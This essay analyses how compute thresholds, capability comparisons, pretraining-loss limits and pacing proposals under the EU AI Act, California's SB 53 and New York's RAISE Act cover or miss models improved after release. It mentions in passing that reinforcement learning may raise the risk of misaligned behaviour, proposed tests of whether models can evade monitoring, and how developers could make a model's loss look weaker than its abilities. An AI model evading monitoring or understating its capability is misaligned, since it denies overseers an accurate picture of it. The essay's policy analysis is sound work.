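It isn't clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the number. It would have to raise it to single out the most advanced models as developers use more computation, but lower it to catch a fixed level of danger as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after.

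### A fixed model and a moving frontier

Suppose a model scores 65 on the invented scale, where danger begins at 60, and took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It is among the most advanced models when it comes out, but a year later the best models score 90. The Commission then raises the computation threshold to 10^26, and users build a scaffold that increases the old model's score to 80.

| Stage | Model's score | Best models' score | Matches the most advanced? | Over the computation threshold? |
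|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 65 | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| A year later | 65 | 90 | No | Yes |
| After the threshold rises | 65 | 90 | No | No |
| After users add a scaffold | 80 | 90 | No | No |

The model is above the danger level in every row and most dangerous in the last, where neither test covers it. In practice, though, it might keep its classification for some time. The definition sets no date for the comparison, and under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. A large advance by other companies could plausibly be such a reason.

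*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission, proposes replacing computation with test scores. Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a statistical method called principal components analysis can combine many scores into one or a few numbers that measure general capability. Regulators could use these numbers to identify an advanced model that took little computation to train, and could retest it after someone improved it. But they would still compare it with the best models, so they would miss the 80-point model in the table.

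### Fine-tuning under the AI Act

The computation count includes pretraining, the generation of artificial training data and fine-tuning before release. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the official guidelines by the law firm Orrick, further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life. A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by calling an improved version a new product.

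According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Those duties cover only the modification.

For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, or under 10^23 operations, so it falls short of the one-third mark by a factor of more than 30. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed what open-weight models can do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets.

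Fine-tuning is also unlikely to push a model over the main threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would need about 11% more to reach 10^25. A scaffold adds no training computation, however much it improves the results. The Commission's power to designate individual models is better suited to these cases because the Commission can consider a model's tools, but officials would have to notice the improvement and judge the result equivalent to the most advanced models.

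### Comparisons in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. It allows two comparisons that reduce a developer's work.

One comparison the Code allows is with a model already known to be safe enough. A developer can treat its new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, creates no materially different ways of causing serious harm, and has no known differences that would increase the risk. The developer must know the reference model well, which is easiest if it built that model itself. The reference model must also have been through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A new model that passes this comparison does not need the outside evaluators the Code otherwise requires.

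This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a well-tested model, and it is stricter than a clause that lets a company copy the weakest safeguards in the industry. But the comparison relies on the original assessment of the reference model. If outsiders have since found a scaffold that makes both models dangerous, the smaller one can still qualify as "similarly safe" even though the reference model is no longer safe.

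The other comparison concerns theft. A developer doesn't have to apply the Code's security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is an availability rule, much like Google DeepMind's provision on theft. Its weakness is that a model can be less capable overall but better at one dangerous task. The exemption doesn't cover misuse by customers, so a developer can't use a stronger open-weight model as a reason to drop its filters.

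### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in later training would therefore be covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

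An outsider who fine-tunes the same model with a hundredth of that computation would not become a frontier developer under the law, because the outsider's own computation would have to reach the threshold. The cumulative count therefore covers companies that keep improving their own models but few of the many people who improve someone else's.

SB 53 places its strictest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law also covers withheld models, because these developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

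The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the general kind of model behind chatbots). A developer can cite a textbook to claim this exclusion, but not a rival's chatbot, so the baseline for such information is close to what was available before AI.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and amendments in 2026 brought it largely into line with California's definitions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further on weaker models by covering a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

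Both state laws may miss more models than their drafters expected. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of the computation used had been too high.

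If Kaplan's count matches the legal one, most of those models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still have to publish a framework if it has trained one model above the 10^26 threshold, but the law would require release reports only for models above it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the lower European threshold. Nobody designed the 10^26 threshold to measure hacking or biological ability, and a model can evidently be among the most capable without reaching it.

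### The June 2026 restrictions

The US government used a more direct method in June 2026, when its export control directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic start restoring Mythos 5 to a limited group of government-approved organisations, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. In the same week, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, citing national security concerns.

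Weaker models stayed on sale. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their own code and would find plenty of flaws. Security companies' own systems, such as AISLE's, were also available. Both defenders and attackers could therefore still find many flaws. The restrictions probably had more effect on exploit building, where the Mythos models had a larger lead.

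Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks. GPT-5.6 models started as a limited preview, but Semgrep was able to test them by August.

A government can restrict named models without calculating their training computation, and it could in principle restrict an old model after someone found a dangerous way to use it. The June order, however, restricted the newest and strongest models. Such orders also don't give other developers a general test for their own models, and they can't recall open weights.

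### Pretraining loss as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining. This measure is closer to ability than computation is.

The usual measure is the loss. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over n tokens

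loss = −(1/n) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n)

A better predictor has a lower loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, GPT-4o typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40% (the geometric mean). A loss of 0.69 would correspond to about 50%.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea with the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to develop safety standards (Mowshowitz,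 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same unpublished text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Some of the change could be an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI acknowledged that the test text was small. If the change is real, a limit based on loss would have given warning of a sharp acceleration.

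The evidence from before 2026 is less favorable to the measure. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Between those releases, in April 2024, progress on a general index of AI capability nearly doubled in speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning were spreading at about that time.

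### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most important is that loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the figures:

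| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The problem is even clearer among weaker models. Anthropic raised the Sonnet models' score by ten points in two steps, and a loss limit would have registered almost none of that gain. The losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own text.

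Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the number by changing how they train or test a model so that its loss looked worse while its useful abilities stayed the same.

Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

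Davidmanheim (2026) makes a more technical criticism in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noting that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 60, the one that splits it into 60 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and the one that splits it into 80 has a loss of 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy.

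Manipulation is harder to prevent, though Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game. If an auditor chose the test text and kept it secret, a company would have more trouble making a strong model look weak on that text alone.

Pachocki had written "perplexity and other measurements", so the two proposals are more alike than they seem in the exchange. Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss and add a score for the finished model's general capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for models the public can't use.

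### Proposals to control the pace

Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators get access to AI companies similar to what employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. The evaluators would examine how models are trained as well as the finished products. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

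Amodei turned this into principles for federal law in the November essay that disclosed the delay in training Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could usually go further.

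Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the total computation a company uses to make AI more capable, instead of the computation used for each model. The limit could be set by law or by voluntary commitment. It would cover research and post-training as well as pretraining, which would close the largest gap in a loss limit. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work.

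Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, gives a reason to prefer company-wide caps. If developers stop at a given model but keep improving their algorithms, they can jump far ahead once the limit lifts, and anyone who steals the algorithms can make that jump sooner.

Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computation as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing the frontier, where large experiments matter most. But a cap on computation would not restrict someone who builds a scaffold or fine-tunes a small model for a few thousand dollars, because that work also needs little computation.

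Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computation. These figures would help a regulator enforce a speed limit, but they concern work inside the company and wouldn't show what customers have done with an older model.

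### Whether each measure catches an improved weaker model

Even if a released model was below a danger threshold when its developer assessed it, the developer might later train it further, an outsider might fine-tune it, or someone might build a better scaffold for it.

| Measure | Further training by the developer | Fine-tuning by an outsider | A better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: comparison with the most advanced models | Only if it reaches their level | Only if it reaches their level | Only if officials test the two together |
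| AI Act: 10^25 operations | Only if the total passes the line | Very rarely | No |
| California and New York: 10^26 operations | Only if the total passes the line | Very rarely | No |
| Pretraining loss | No, unless it includes more pretraining | No, in most cases | No |
| General capability index | Yes, if the gain is broad | Only if someone retests the model | Only if the test includes the scaffold |
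| Order naming a model | If officials notice | If officials notice | If officials notice |

A capability index works best because it measures results, but it can hide a narrow gain. If an index is a simple average of 40 tests, two of them about hacking, and later training doubles both hacking scores from 20 to 40, the index rises by only one point. GLM-5.3 made a large gain on exploit tests without a new base model. The base model's loss would have stayed the same, and a general index might have shown only a small part of the change.

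Direct tests of the dangerous ability would detect such a gain if someone repeated them with current tools. SB 53 comes closest to requiring this, because large developers must publish thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and explain how they assess them. But the companies write those thresholds themselves and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons for the change.
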